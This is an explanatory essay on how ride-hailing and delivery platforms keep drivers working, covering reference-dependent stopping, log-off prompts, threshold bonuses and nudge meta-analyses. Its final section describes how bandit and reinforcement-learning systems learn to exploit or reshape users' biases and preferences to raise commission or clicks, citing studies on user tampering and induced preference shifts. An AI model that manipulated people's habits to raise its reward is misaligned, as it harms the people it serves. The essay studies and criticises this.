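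This overall figure depends heavily on what the researchers control for. When they controlled only for hours, income had no effect. When they also controlled for driver, time and date, 10 per cent more income raised the chance of stopping by 8.3 per cent. Adding location cut that to about 3 per cent, since a good fare sometimes ends near the driver's home or garage, where stopping is convenient. The published version of Farber's 2015 study implied an effect of about 9 per cent on day shifts and less than 1 per cent on night shifts. Thakral and Tô found nearly the same effect on both.

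The timing of the income made a much larger difference:

| When the driver earned the extra $26 | Increase in the chance of stopping at 8.5 hours | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hours 1 to 3 | about 0% | 13.2% |
| Hour 4 | 1.0% (not significant) | 13.3% |
| Hour 5 | 3.6% | 13.7% |
| Hour 6 | 4.9% | 13.8% |
| Hour 7 | 7.9% | 14.2% |
| Hour 8 | 10.2% | 14.6% |

For comparison, ten more minutes of work raised the chance of stopping by a little over 7 per cent. An unexpected $26 in the eighth hour therefore had about the same effect as 15 more minutes of driving, while the same money before lunch had no effect. The pattern was similar at other points between 5.5 and 11 hours into the shift.

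Neither of the older theories predicts this. If drivers have a fixed daily target, each dollar brings them equally close to it, whenever they earn it. In the standard model, a few extra dollars should not matter at any time of day.

### How fast the reference point moves

Thakral and Tô explain the pattern with a reference point that catches up with events. After each trip $t$, the driver's reference point $I^r$ moves part of the way towards what the driver now expects to earn that day, $E_t$:

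$$I^r_t = \theta\, I^r_{t-1} + (1-\theta)\, E_t$$

If $\theta$ is 1, the reference point stays where it was in the morning, and the driver has a fixed target. If $\theta$ is 0, the reference point adjusts at once, so no surprise feels like a gain or a loss and the driver behaves as in the standard model. The best estimate was 0.84 per trip, which means the reference point adjusts to about 40 per cent of a surprise within an hour and 90 per cent within four hours.

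Suppose a driver expects to make $270 and then gets an airport trip that pays $50 more than usual. The driver now expects $320 for the day. An hour later, the driver's reference point has risen from $270 to $290, so the driver is $30 closer to it than on a normal day and more inclined to stop. Four hours later it has reached $315, and only $5 of the windfall still affects the decision to stop.

This helps reconcile the earlier findings. Most surprises have time to wear off over a whole day, so drivers' behaviour looks close to the standard model in studies of daily hours. It also affects how to interpret experiments such as the field experiment by Andersen and colleagues (2018), which Thakral and Tô discuss. It tested for income targets by giving workers unexpected cash in the morning. If the workers carry on as usual, they may have no reference point, or they may have adjusted to the money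 by the afternoon.

The estimates also imply loss aversion, with a dollar below the reference point counting about 2.6 times as much as one above it. The figure was about 2 with a fixed target and ranged from 1.5 to 5.2 in other versions of the model. These values best fit when drivers stopped, assuming that loss aversion was the reason, so they cannot be used to settle how loss-averse people are. Thakral and Tô also considered whether drivers were responding to what caught their attention, and their main evidence does not depend on which explanation is right.

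### Other reasons to stop after a good hour

A busy hour might be more tiring. Thakral and Tô checked this by using the speed of nearby taxis to isolate gains from light traffic, which lets a driver earn more without working harder. The estimates became less precise, but recent earnings still had a strong effect. Drivers might also skip breaks when business is good and tire sooner, but the records showed the opposite.

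Higher recent earnings predicted better opportunities in the hours that followed, so if drivers took a good hour as a sign that demand was about to fall, they were guessing poorly. A good day did not predict anything about the next day, so drivers also had no reason to save their energy for tomorrow.

A shortage of cash doesn't explain the pattern either. Owning a cab's licence requires savings or the ability to borrow, yet drivers who owned theirs responded more strongly to recent earnings than other drivers did. The response was also especially strong among drivers whose hours varied most from day to day, who were probably freer to choose when to stop.

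Only the result for experience conflicts with the earlier studies. Thakral and Tô found no stronger response among drivers who first appeared in the records after March 2013, and no significant change as those drivers gained experience. This finding and Farber's can both be right, because Farber measured how a driver's hours vary with the day's pay. A driver may learn which days are worth a long shift and still feel like going home after an unusually good hour. But experience may protect drivers less than Uber's research suggested.

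### Cancelled bookings and other trades

*Taxi Drivers' Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* studies how drivers in Singapore respond when they lose money because a passenger cancels or fails to appear. These losses are a cleaner test of income targets than good and bad hours, because drivers have little control over which bookings fall through.

After a cancellation or no-show, drivers worked longer and earned more per hour. The effect on when they stopped was strongest when their income was close to the average for a shift, and disappeared when it was far below or above. That fits a reference point near a normal day's income. The response was greatest in the first hour and faded quickly afterwards, much as in New York. The effect remained after the researchers allowed for the time lost to a failed booking, which could also have led drivers to stay out longer.

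Drivers with flexible schedules tended to extend their shifts. Others made up the money by taking shorter breaks, accepting more jobs and driving faster. Shift lengths alone would not show these changes, which could affect the safety of drivers and their passengers.

Research on other trades has produced mixed results. Gerald Oettinger found in 1999 that more stadium vendors turned up for work when they could expect higher pay. Both the standard model and a model with expectations as the reference point predict this. Ernst Fehr and Lorenz Goette raised the commission of bicycle messengers in an experiment published in 2007. The messengers worked more shifts but put less effort into each one, which Fehr and Goette took as a sign of reference dependence. However, they had announced the increase in advance, and the messengers may have put in less effort because the extra shifts tired them.

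Thakral and Tô list studies that found negative wage elasticities among pear packers in California and swordfish fishermen in Hawaii, and others that found positive ones among lobster fishermen in Florida and taxi drivers in Stockholm. If reference points adjust within hours, the sign of a daily elasticity is not a good test of whether workers have them. A positive elasticity would not rule out a response to the last hour's pay, though a negative one would still be a reason to investigate further.

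### What a platform could exploit

A platform could not count on most drivers having a fixed daily target. It could more plausibly use their reaction to recent earnings, for which there is evidence from both New York and Singapore. The best time to act would be shortly before a driver would otherwise stop, because a disappointment in the first hours of a shift has mostly worn off by then. Thakral and Tô also found that the previous day's earnings had no significant effect. A platform that records every trip can estimate when a driver is likely to stop.

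The effect on any one driver would be small. Suppose 10,000 drivers finish a trip after about 8.5 hours. Normally about 1,320 of them would stop there. If each had earned $26 less than expected in the last hour, about 135 fewer would stop, assuming a shortfall affects drivers as strongly as a surplus. The platform would then have about 135 more cars available. Each driver's chance of stopping would fall by just over one percentage point, a change they would be unlikely to notice.

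These figures come from taxi drivers, and app drivers may respond differently. They may react more strongly, because most have no colleague waiting to take over the car at five o'clock, and in New York the drivers with more freedom over their hours reacted more. But those who own their cars may react less, because they don't have an obvious sum to recover each day, as a taxi driver does after paying more than $100 to lease a cab. The estimates also concern money that drivers actually earned or failed to earn, and a message about a goal may have a weaker effect, or none.

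Drivers' reaction to recent earnings, like a fixed income target, can work against a platform. A driver who goes home after an unusually good hour often leaves when the next hour would have paid well too. In that case, accurate information about demand could help both the driver and the platform.

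## The messages, defaults and bonuses that keep drivers working

Uber has tried to keep drivers on the road by setting goals for them. Noam Scheiber described this and several related techniques in *How Uber Uses Psychological Tricks to Push Its Drivers' Buttons*, a 2017 *New York Times* investigation. Scheiber interviewed drivers and Uber officials, so the article is good evidence that Uber used these techniques, but it gives much less evidence of how well they worked.

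### A goal at the moment of logging off

Early on New Year's Day 2016, an Uber driver in Florida tried to log off. The app showed the headline "Make it to $330" and told the driver that another $10 would bring net earnings to that figure. It offered two buttons, "Go offline" and "Keep driving", with the second already highlighted. Other drivers saw how close they were to matching their earnings at the same point a week earlier. Wharton Magazine gives more examples, including a message that one more ride would take the driver past $333, which is not a round number.

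The prompt is meant to act on loss aversion. If the driver adopts $330 as a reference point, going home with $320 feels like falling short. But evidence that drivers have targets of their own does not prove that a platform's arbitrary target works. A driver who wanted $300 has already passed it, and a driver who never thinks in daily totals may tap "Go offline". The laboratory experiment by Campos-Mercade and colleagues doesn't prove it either, because it raised people's expectations by giving them a real chance of earning $20, whereas the prompt offers no money beyond the ordinary fare.

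There is also some evidence that drivers' stated income targets have little effect on when they stop. *Understanding working time and relocation choices of ridehailing drivers* (2024) analysed 1,067 answers to hypothetical choices about whether to keep driving. Drivers of every type were more willing to continue when hourly earnings were higher, and there was little sign of an earnings threshold, even among those who said they had an earnings target. Drivers with a target for hours, however, did become less willing to continue once they reached it. Drivers may behave differently at the end of a real shift than they do in a questionnaire. But if a driver's own earnings target has so little effect, a number supplied by an app could easily have less.

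Even if the prompt keeps drivers working, the earnings goal might not be the reason. The highlighted button makes staying the easier choice, and the extra screen gives the driver a moment to reconsider. Uber could test whether the goal matters by showing some drivers the same two buttons without the $330. Scheiber reported no result from such a test and no figure for how many drivers stayed.

### Progress, gauges and badges

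New Uber drivers could earn a signing bonus by completing 25 rides. Uber's data scientists had found that drivers were much less likely to quit after reaching that number, so the company experimented with encouraging messages, such as one congratulating drivers on being almost halfway there. The log-off prompt similarly showed a gauge with its needle just short of a dollar sign.

Both rely on what psychologists call the goal gradient, the tendency to try harder as a reward gets closer. Sinchaisri's *Designing and Sequencing Incentives for Gig Economy Workers* cites research on it going back to 1932. A message about the signing bonus is also useful, since the bonus is real money and a new driver would probably want to know how far away it is.

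The drop in quitting after 25 rides is weaker evidence that the messages keep drivers working than it seems. People who dislike the work tend to leave early, so those who complete 25 rides are mostly people who would have stayed anyway. Encouragement might keep a doubtful driver working until the bonus but delay their quitting by only a week. To measure the effect, Uber would need to compare how long new drivers stayed with and without the messages.

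Uber also gave drivers badges for things like excellent service. A badge costs the company almost nothing, and drivers can always earn another. Wharton Magazine quotes the Wharton economist Iwan Barankay on Uber's motives: "They want to motivate people through incentives without having to pay them." The magazine compares the badges to games such as Candy Crush, in which players repeat an action for an occasional small reward.

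Barankay had used a similar trick as a doctoral student, counting surveys in batches of 20 to get through hundreds of them. The batches were as arbitrary as $330, but they served a purpose Barankay had chosen. Drivers who enjoy collecting badges, or who use them to get through a planned shift, aren't worse off either. The badges become a problem if they lead drivers to accept work they would turn down after thinking about the pay.

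Researchers have measured the effects of some of Uber's nudges, which change how a choice is presented without changing the options or the pay. Athey, Castillo and Chandar (2019), in *Service Quality on Online Platforms*, used telemetry, automatic records of how a car is driven, to study the effects of ratings, incentives and nudges on driving quality, but not on how long drivers worked.

### The next trip as the default

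Uber also began sending drivers their next trip before the current one had ended. Scheiber compared this to Netflix, which starts the next episode unless the viewer intervenes. Uber's practice takes advantage of people's tendency to keep the default. Instead of deciding after each passenger whether to look for another, drivers have to interrupt a chain of trips to stop. An Uber official told Scheiber that the default was for drivers "to do as much work as there is to do".

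Uber added a pause button after drivers complained that the trips never stopped, even to let them use the toilet. The company's general defence was that any driver could stop work by tapping a button. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because defaults influence people even when they are free to change them.

Automatic dispatch also benefits drivers by cutting the time they spend waiting unpaid. If a driver earns $12 a trip and the feature raises the number of trips from two to three an hour, pay rises from $24 to $36 an hour. The driver in the earlier example, whose effort becomes more costly through the day, would then work 9 hours instead of 6, even without any bias. Longer shifts after automatic dispatch is introduced would therefore not show that it exploits drivers. A better test would give two groups of drivers the same short waits, but ask one group to tap a button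 before each new trip.

### Texts under female names

Some of Uber's local managers texted drivers to tell them where to go. Most drivers were men, and some male managers signed their texts with a woman's name because they found that more drivers responded. A former manager in Dallas described messages from "Laura" telling drivers that a concert was about to end.

Uber's managers may have been right about how drivers responded, but Scheiber gave no figures. The technique is closer to deception than to exploiting a bias, because Laura did not exist, even if the concert was real. Any harm would depend on whether drivers went somewhere less profitable because they thought they were doing Laura a favour.

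### Lyft's test of gains against losses

Lyft compared two messages in 2013, when its drivers could sign up for shifts in advance. Consultants showed one group of inexperienced drivers that they could earn about $15 more an hour by moving from a slow period, such as Tuesday morning, to a busy one, such as Friday night. They showed another group the same difference as money the drivers were losing by staying with the slow period. According to Scheiber, the loss message did more to move drivers into busy hours.

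This is the most direct evidence in the investigation that wording alone can change when drivers work. The financial facts were the same for both groups, so the difference between them should come from the framing. But the article doesn't report the size of the effect or the number of drivers, and the result applies only to beginners. It also concerns which shifts drivers choose in advance, not when they decide to go home.

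Lyft decided not to use the loss version. Scheiber saw this as a sign that Lyft drew a firmer line against manipulation than Uber did. But the loss message may not have harmed many drivers, since moving from Tuesday to Friday earns a driver $15 more an hour, which a beginner may not have known. The message was worst for drivers who valued Friday evenings at home at more than $15 an hour but agreed to work because the word "losing" alarmed them.

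### Bonuses paid only at a threshold

Bonuses can keep drivers working even when they are plainly worded. In *Rideshare Transparency*, Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2024) give the example of an Uber Quest, which might pay an extra $25 for completing 10 trips within a set period. A driver who stops after nine trips gets none of the bonus, and trips beyond the tenth don't increase it.

The driver from the earlier example earns $24 an hour, or $12 for each half-hour trip, and goes home after 6 hours and 12 trips. Beyond that point, effort costs more than the fares bring in. If the driver continues until hour $H$, the total shortfall is

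$$\underbrace{2H^2 - 2 \times 6^2}_{\text{extra effort}} - \underbrace{24(H-6)}_{\text{extra fares}} = 2(H-6)^2$$

A $25 bonus is worth pursuing as long as this shortfall is less than $25. The platform could therefore set the threshold at 19 trips, which take 9.5 hours. The shortfall is then $24.50, so the driver works 3.5 extra hours and ends up 50 cents better off.

A threshold bonus is a cheap way to buy those hours. To keep the driver working for 9.5 hours by raising the hourly rate, the platform would have to pay $38 an hour at the end of the shift, because the driver wouldn't keep working for less. That is an extra $14 for each of the 3.5 additional hours, or $49 in total. The threshold bonus costs about half as much because it only has to cover the driver's total shortfall over those hours, not make each one worthwhile.

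The incentive to keep driving is strongest just below the bonus threshold. After 18 trips, the next one earns the driver $37 including the bonus, for effort worth $18.50. The trip after that earns only $12 for effort worth $19.50, so the driver goes home.

This can keep drivers working on bad days too. Suppose business is slow and the driver has completed only 17 trips after 9.5 hours. If the remaining two take an hour, they bring in $49 for effort worth $40. Continuing makes sense, even though a driver who had foreseen the slow day would have gone home hours earlier. The original plan may be biased, if drivers regularly underestimate how long a bonus takes to earn, but the decision to continue is not. The driver also depends on the platform to supply the last two trips.

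Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, offers couriers bonuses for reaching delivery thresholds. *A General Framework for Budgeted Threshold Incentives on Request* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical offer of one reward for 40 deliveries in a week and a larger one for 55. A threshold that couriers would reach anyway produces no extra work, and they ignore one that is far out of reach. The software therefore groups couriers by recent activity and aims for thresholds just above their usual number of deliveries. If couriers work more to reach a threshold, the software may move them to a more active group, with a higher threshold next time.

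Wu and colleagues describe the extra effort as "freely chosen" and clearly rewarded. That description is fair if couriers judge the burden correctly. The researchers tested the software's cost forecasts on the records of 3,000 couriers over 45 weeks, but they had to simulate how couriers would respond to new offers because the records couldn't show this. The paper is strong evidence of how a large platform wants to place its bonuses, but it doesn't measure how much longer real couriers work because of them.

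Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The Incentive Game Under Target Effects in Ridesharing*, used data from a large ride-hailing platform to model the best bonuses for drivers with daily income targets. They also report evidence that the platform's drivers work towards such targets, which the drivers set for themselves rather than receive from an app.

Sinchaisri ran a field experiment with a food-delivery platform in Thailand. For two months, the bonus scheme in each of 30 regions changed from week to week. Some schemes required a number of hours online and others a number of orders. Some reset each day, while others rewarded a streak of several days. Bonuses for hours generally cost less per extra hour of availability than bonuses for orders, although the ranking varied between regions and between more and less active couriers.

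The effect of a scheme also depended on what couriers had received the week before. Sinchaisri suggests that a week of regular work may build a routine, which makes the next week's bonus more effective. He also suggests that a generous bonus may raise couriers' reference point for earnings, so that a smaller one the following week disappoints them. A platform that uses bonuses to get more work this week may therefore have to pay more for the same work later.

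### How much couriers depend on bonuses

These bonuses are a substantial part of some couriers' income. For *Forced Volatility*, Sekharan, Kasliwal and colleagues (2026) collected pay screenshots from couriers at a few small warehouses in Delhi used by Blinkit, an Indian company that delivers groceries within minutes. On average, the couriers earned about 2,537 rupees a week in basic pay and 828 rupees in incentives. Incentives made up 23.5 per cent of weekly earnings.

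That average comes from only 23 weekly records, and the amounts varied greatly. The researchers had hoped to follow the same couriers over time, but many stopped sending data or left the job. The couriers who responded may not be typical of one company's workforce in Delhi, let alone of couriers elsewhere.

Sekharan and colleagues conclude that Blinkit uses incentives to control when, where and how much couriers work. Part of their evidence is that incentives made up a smaller share of earnings when pay per order was higher. However, a fixed bonus becomes a smaller share of income whenever other pay rises, so this pattern would appear even if Blinkit were not trying to control couriers. Weeks with higher incentives also had higher total earnings, but couriers who work more earn more of both. The records show that couriers depend on incentives, but not how many hours the incentives add.

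This dependence limits a courier's choices. Blinkit changes its rates several times a day and doesn't tell couriers what incentives to expect in the coming days. A courier who needs the last quarter of the week's income may work towards a threshold out of necessity rather than bias.

### When a bonus feels like something to lose

Loss-averse workers will do more to reach a threshold if they think of the bonus as already theirs. If the driver with the $25 bonus feels that missing it would be twice as bad as gaining it would be good, the driver will accept a shortfall of up to $50. The platform can then raise the threshold to 21 trips, or 10.5 hours, where the shortfall is $40.50. The bonus is still $25, so the driver ends up $15.50 worse off if the extra weight on the loss is a mistake. With a loss-aversion ratio of 1.31, one of the lower estimates, the driver would go as far as 20 trips and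 lose $7.

Some employers have tried to create this feeling by paying a bonus in advance and taking it back if the worker misses the target. In *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025) tested the idea with a car manufacturer that paid its dealers large bonuses for meeting monthly sales targets. The researchers randomly assigned 294 dealerships to receive the bonuses before or after the month's sales, with $66 million at stake.

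Dealers who received the money in advance sold 2.31 fewer cars a month, a fall of about 4 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, since chance would produce a difference at least this large about 9 per cent of the time if advance payment had no effect. But sales showed no sign of the expected increase, and a fall of this size would have cost the dealers $45 million in revenue over four months.

Pierce and colleagues found a likely reason in how the sales were distributed. Each dealer had separate targets for two groups of cars, one with a larger bonus than the other. With advance payment, fewer dealers finished the month just below the target for the larger bonus. Some had sold more of those cars to reach it, while others had fallen further behind, with some evidence that they had turned to the other group of cars instead. Sales of the cars with the smaller bonus fell overall.

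Their theory explains why loss aversion can have this effect. A worker who fears losing a bonus will do whatever makes the loss less likely, which may not mean working harder. If working harder is the only way to protect the bonus, as in many laboratory tasks, loss framing should increase output or leave it unchanged. If workers can also protect the bonus by choosing safer work or neglecting other tasks, output may fall. A driver who needs three more trips for a bonus might turn down a long airport run in favour of short journeys, even if the airport run pays better. The theory also predicts little effect on workers who are far above or below the threshold.

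Pierce and colleagues report that earlier field tests of loss framing found effects close to zero on average, while laboratory tests found large gains. They attribute part of the gap to small laboratory studies that were published because their results were striking. Barankay told Wharton Magazine that loss framing "made no difference at all" in his own experiments.

Loss framing failed in some field tests, but it raised output in one with 1,000 workers in Uganda. In *Toward an Understanding of the Welfare Effects of Nudges*, Bulte, List and van Soest compared gain and loss contracts among these workers and estimated that loss framing reduced their welfare modestly. They suggest that some workers may have welcomed the threat of a loss as a way to make themselves work. A platform could make the same argument about its drivers, but the argument would be more convincing if drivers could choose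 between the two kinds of bonus.

### What the apps use now

The promotions that Nagaraj Rao and colleagues describe in Uber's app mostly involve money. The table's last column gives the bias each feature could act on, judging by its design.

| Feature | What the driver sees | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|
| Surge pricing | Higher pay in areas of high demand | None needed |
| Boost | Extra pay for trips from certain zones at certain times | None needed |
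| Quest | A bonus for reaching a number of trips or a level of earnings | Goal gradient, loss aversion, optimism about the time needed |
| Trip Radar | A list of nearby requests to choose from | None obvious |
| Status tiers, from Blue to Diamond | Rewards linked to measures such as acceptance and cancellation rates | Loss aversion, if the driver fears dropping a tier |

Their description of these promotions doesn't include the "Make it to $330" prompt. Scheiber's article is good evidence that Uber used the prompt in 2016, but not that drivers still see it today. Uber clearly still uses threshold bonuses, however, and Meituan's paper shows that work on developing them continues.

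Nagaraj Rao and colleagues interviewed nine drivers and analysed more than a million Reddit posts and comments from Uber and Lyft drivers. They found that promotions were one of four areas in which drivers lacked the information they needed to make good decisions. Even a driver with no behavioural bias can lose money if they don't understand the terms of a Quest, and clearer terms would help.

### How much the tricks add

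Jonathan Hall, an economist at Uber, told Scheiber that the psychological techniques were "icing on the cake". Hall had better access to Uber's data than any outsider, but his employer was being criticised for using these techniques. Barankay, who had no such interest, largely agreed, believing that few of the techniques are robust and that Uber's market power matters much more.

Lyft's later experience also suggests that money and information can motivate drivers without tricks. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) studied what happened when Lyft introduced an earnings guarantee and told drivers more about their pay. Drivers worked longer, completed more trips and earned more per hour. The effect was especially strong among drivers who were less tolerant of uncertain income. Because Lyft made both changes together, the study can't show how much each contributed.

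Research on nudges in other areas gives some idea of how much a message alone might add. A 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues combined 447 estimates and found a substantial average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. But studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected for this and found an average of 0.04, with a 95 per cent probability that the true average lies between 0 and 0.14.

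After the correction, there was strong evidence against any average effect for nudges that provide information. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as its default, the average effect was 0.12 and the evidence was inconclusive. If these results carry over to driving, automatic dispatch is more likely to extend a shift than a message about $330.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that an average near zero can hide nudges that work well. The correction methods assume that true effects are spread evenly around their average, so they imply that many nudges backfired and went unpublished. The same data would also fit if most nudges did very little and a few did a lot. Even in the corrected models, the nudges that worked in the intended direction had an average effect between 0.26 and 0.44. This variation matters for platforms, because one that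 tests many messages can discard the failures.

Two larger bodies of evidence point to small but real average effects. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from 6,327 randomised trials of nudges, incentives and other methods. The average effect was 0.173 standard deviations before correction for publication bias and 0.063 afterwards. DellaVigna and Linos avoided publication bias by obtaining the complete records of two organisations that test nudges for governments. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that these 126 trials covered 23 million people, and that the nudges raised the share who did what was encouraged by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The average in trials published in academic journals was 8.7 points.

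An effect of 1.4 points could still be valuable to a platform. Suppose 50,000 drivers see a log-off prompt each night and it leads 1.4 per cent of them to drive an extra hour. The platform gains 700 hours of driving a night, or about 255,000 a year, at almost no cost. If each hour earns the platform $10 and leaves the driver $4 worse off, as in the earlier example of a raised target, the platform gains about $2.6 million a year and drivers lose about $1 million.

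If the loss were spread evenly, a driver who works 250 nights a year would stay late on three or four of them and lose only about $14. But the same total could come from about 1,000 drivers who give in to the prompt every night they work. Each would put in 250 extra hours a year and lose $1,000.

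## How a learning system finds a bias nobody told it about

If about 1,000 drivers give in to a log-off prompt every night, a platform gains by finding them, and it can do so without knowing any psychology. Suppose it lets a bandit algorithm choose what drivers see when they tap the button to log off. One screen has no message, another shows the day's earnings, and a third shows that those earnings are $10 short of a round number. The algorithm's only reward is the commission the driver brings in after tapping the button, which is $10 if the driver stays for another hour and nothing otherwise. The rates below are invented.

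| Screen | Drivers who stay | Average added commission |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 5% | $0.50 |
| Day's total | 7% | $0.70 |
| "$10 short" | 15% | $1.50 |

In an ordinary A/B test, telling the "$10 short" screen from the day's total would take this many log-offs per screen:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[0.07\times 0.93 + 0.15\times 0.85\right]}{(0.15-0.07)^2} \approx 236$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. The term in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. The gap between the two rates is squared, so small differences take far longer to find. It would take about 2,200 log-offs per screen to distinguish the effect of showing the day's total from that of showing no message. A message with a strong effect can be detected early, whatever the reason for the effect.

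A bandit algorithm starts to favour the more effective screen while the test is still running. After 100 showings of each screen with typical results, Thompson sampling would choose the "$10 short" screen for about 95 per cent of the next log-offs. After 236 showings of each, or 708 in total, that share would be more than 99 per cent. On a platform with 50,000 log-offs a night, 708 showings are about one in seventy of a single night's log-offs.

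The algorithm stores only which screen appeared and how much commission followed. It has no concept of loss aversion, and it would treat a useful notice about a concert the same way. If the extra hour leaves a driver $4 worse off, the data don't record that loss.

Engineers can also write a bias into a system directly. Wu, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2019) did this in a simulation of police patrols in *Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias*. Their planner used a formula from prospect theory for how people misjudge probabilities, and allocated patrol hours so that criminals would expect to gain more than they did. In a worked example, one action was worth 2.5 and another 2.3, but the formula predicted that a person would value them at 1.86 and 2.07 and pick the worse one. A planner like this fails if the theory is wrong, whereas a bandit needs no theory but can only choose among screens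 that somebody has written.

The language-learning app Duolingo runs a real system much like the invented one. Duolingo's *hi its duo the ai behind the meme* explains that staff write the practice reminders and a bandit picks one for each learner each day, with a completed lesson as the reward. The company first analysed about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days, and has released the data, which record whether each learner responded within two hours. Some reminders worked much better than others. Within weeks of launching the bandit, the company saw more learners completing lessons, though the post gives no percentages.

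The post jokes that most people have swiped away a reminder and "probably felt a bit guilty". If guilt makes a reminder work, the reward will favour wording that causes guilt, even though nobody has labelled the wording that way. Most learners presumably want to practise, so many may be glad of the push. For a driver who has already decided to go home, a push to keep working goes against that decision.

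### Which drivers get the prompt

A contextual bandit can also use what the platform knows about the driver. Suppose it records how long each driver has worked for the platform and whether tonight's earnings are below what such a driver would expect on that weekday. The invented rates might then break down like this:

| Driver at log-off | Share of log-offs | No message | Day's total | "$10 short" |
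|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, below expected earnings | 20% | 5% | 8% | 40% |
| New, at or above | 20% | 5% | 6% | 14% |
| Experienced, below | 30% | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| Experienced, at or above | 30% | 5% | 6% | 4% |

The averages are the same as before, but the prompt's effect now varies widely between drivers. New drivers who are short of their expected total respond so strongly that roughly 20 log-offs per screen would be enough to distinguish the prompt from no message. The algorithm therefore finds the most easily influenced drivers first. For experienced drivers who have had a good night, the prompt does slightly worse than no message, so the algorithm learns to show them the day's total.

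Targeting adds little when the platform loses almost nothing by prompting someone who ignores it. In that case, choosing the best screen for each group raises the share of drivers who stay from 15 per cent to only 15.6 per cent. Targeting matters much more if prompts lose their effect with repetition. Duolingo found that its reminders did, and that new ones were especially persuasive, so its engineers had to make the algorithm hold back reminders a learner had seen recently. *Dynamic Planning and Learning under Recovering Rewards* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2021) studies the general problem, in which an option's expected reward drops after each use and recovers while it rests.

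Suppose the platform therefore sends only 10,000 prompts for the night's 50,000 log-offs. If it picks drivers at random, about 1,000 more of them stay than would have without a message. If it picks the new drivers who are short of their expected total, about 3,500 more stay.

It isn't clear whether new drivers are the most susceptible. Uber's research suggested they are, but Thakral and Tô found no sign of it in New York. A platform wouldn't have to settle the question, because its algorithm would shift towards whichever group responded. The algorithm couldn't distinguish a driver who stays because the rent is due from one who stays because earning only $320 feels like a failure.

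Learning about one driver at a time is slow. If a driver logs off once a night, showing them each of two screens 236 times would take 472 nights, and many drivers would have quit by then. A practical system has to pool drivers with similar records and assume that a new driver will behave like earlier ones, so its targeting of individuals is a guess based on the group.

### When tonight's screen changes next month's driver

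A bandit algorithm treats each log-off as if it came from a new person. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the software company Adobe and two universities, calls such methods myopic because they ignore how one recommendation affects later visits. Reinforcement learning evaluates a person's visits together. In the paper's example, a car maker's website might show a finance offer and a servicing deal before a discount, because visitors who see the discount first either accept it or leave.

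This ability to plan ahead also lets a system profit from changing people. Suppose a driver has never thought in daily totals, but starts to after seeing the total at log-off for 20 nights. From then on, the driver keeps working after 30 per cent of "$10 short" screens instead of 15 per cent. Showing that screen from the start brings in an average of $1.50 a night, while showing the total first brings in $0.70 a night for 20 nights and $3 a night afterwards.

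The second plan overtakes the first on the 31st night, and after 100 nights it has earned $254, compared with $150 for the first. A system that plans 30 nights ahead would use the driver's present habits, while one that plans further ahead would change them. No study shows that drivers respond this way, but if they did, the reward would favour changing their habits.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the general problem. A system that predicts what people will click can improve by making better predictions or by making people more predictable. Accuracy, the usual measure of success, rewards both. Commission likewise rises whether the system serves drivers better or makes them easier to keep at work.

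*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a simulation in which a system learned to exploit a bias nobody had told it about. The system made 30 recommendations to each user from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources, and earned a reward for each click. The researchers programmed the simulated users to become more attached to their own side whenever they saw material from the other side.

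With left-wing users, the system spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their preferences. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. This made them more partisan, and the system then got more clicks by showing them left-wing articles. It used reactions in this way with every user except the centrist.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering". Under their test, a system exploits tampering if it would have learned to make different recommendations in a world where recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences. In the driver example, the 20 nights of daily totals count as tampering because they help the system only by changing the driver. The "$10 short" prompt on its own can exploit a bias the driver already has without counting as tampering.

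The researchers built the effect on users into the simulation, and the system learned to exploit it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) also used simulated users. A system trained with reinforcement learning drove their preferences towards a single point, and a myopic system did the same to a lesser degree. According to the paper, nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

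### Why a short horizon is not a reliable safeguard

A designer could try to prevent such plans by rewarding only the next hour's commission. Krueger and colleagues distinguish an incentive that exists, meaning some behaviour would raise the reward, from one that the training method reveals to the system. A short horizon usually hides the incentive to change people but does not remove it.

Researchers used a simple game to test whether agents trained only on the current round would learn to sacrifice points for a later gain. In each round, an agent could give up half a point to gain a full point in the next. Such agents should refuse the trade, and under ordinary training most did. The researchers then added an outer process that repeatedly replaced the weakest fifth of the agents with copies of the strongest. Many agents now learned to make the sacrifice, although each still trained only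 on the current round. Some agents trained with Q-learning, another common method, learned to do so without the outer process.

A company creates its own outer process when it runs several versions of a system and keeps the most profitable. If it judges them on a month's commission, it could select one that changes drivers' habits, even if each version optimises only for the next hour. The system's behaviour may therefore depend on the period over which the company judges it rather than the horizon written into the software, though this is an inference from a toy game.

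Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how planning further ahead can make it worthwhile for a system to influence its users. In one example, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by recommending conspiracy content. Bob dislikes the first recommendation, which scores −100, but he likes the later ones, which score 100 each. A system that plans only one step ahead does not convert Bob, while one that plans for more than two steps does.

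The paper proves a more general result for a simplified model in which a person's preferences can change once and never change back. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system with a long enough horizon will cause the change. The driver in the invented example meets this condition, since $3 a night is more than $1.50.

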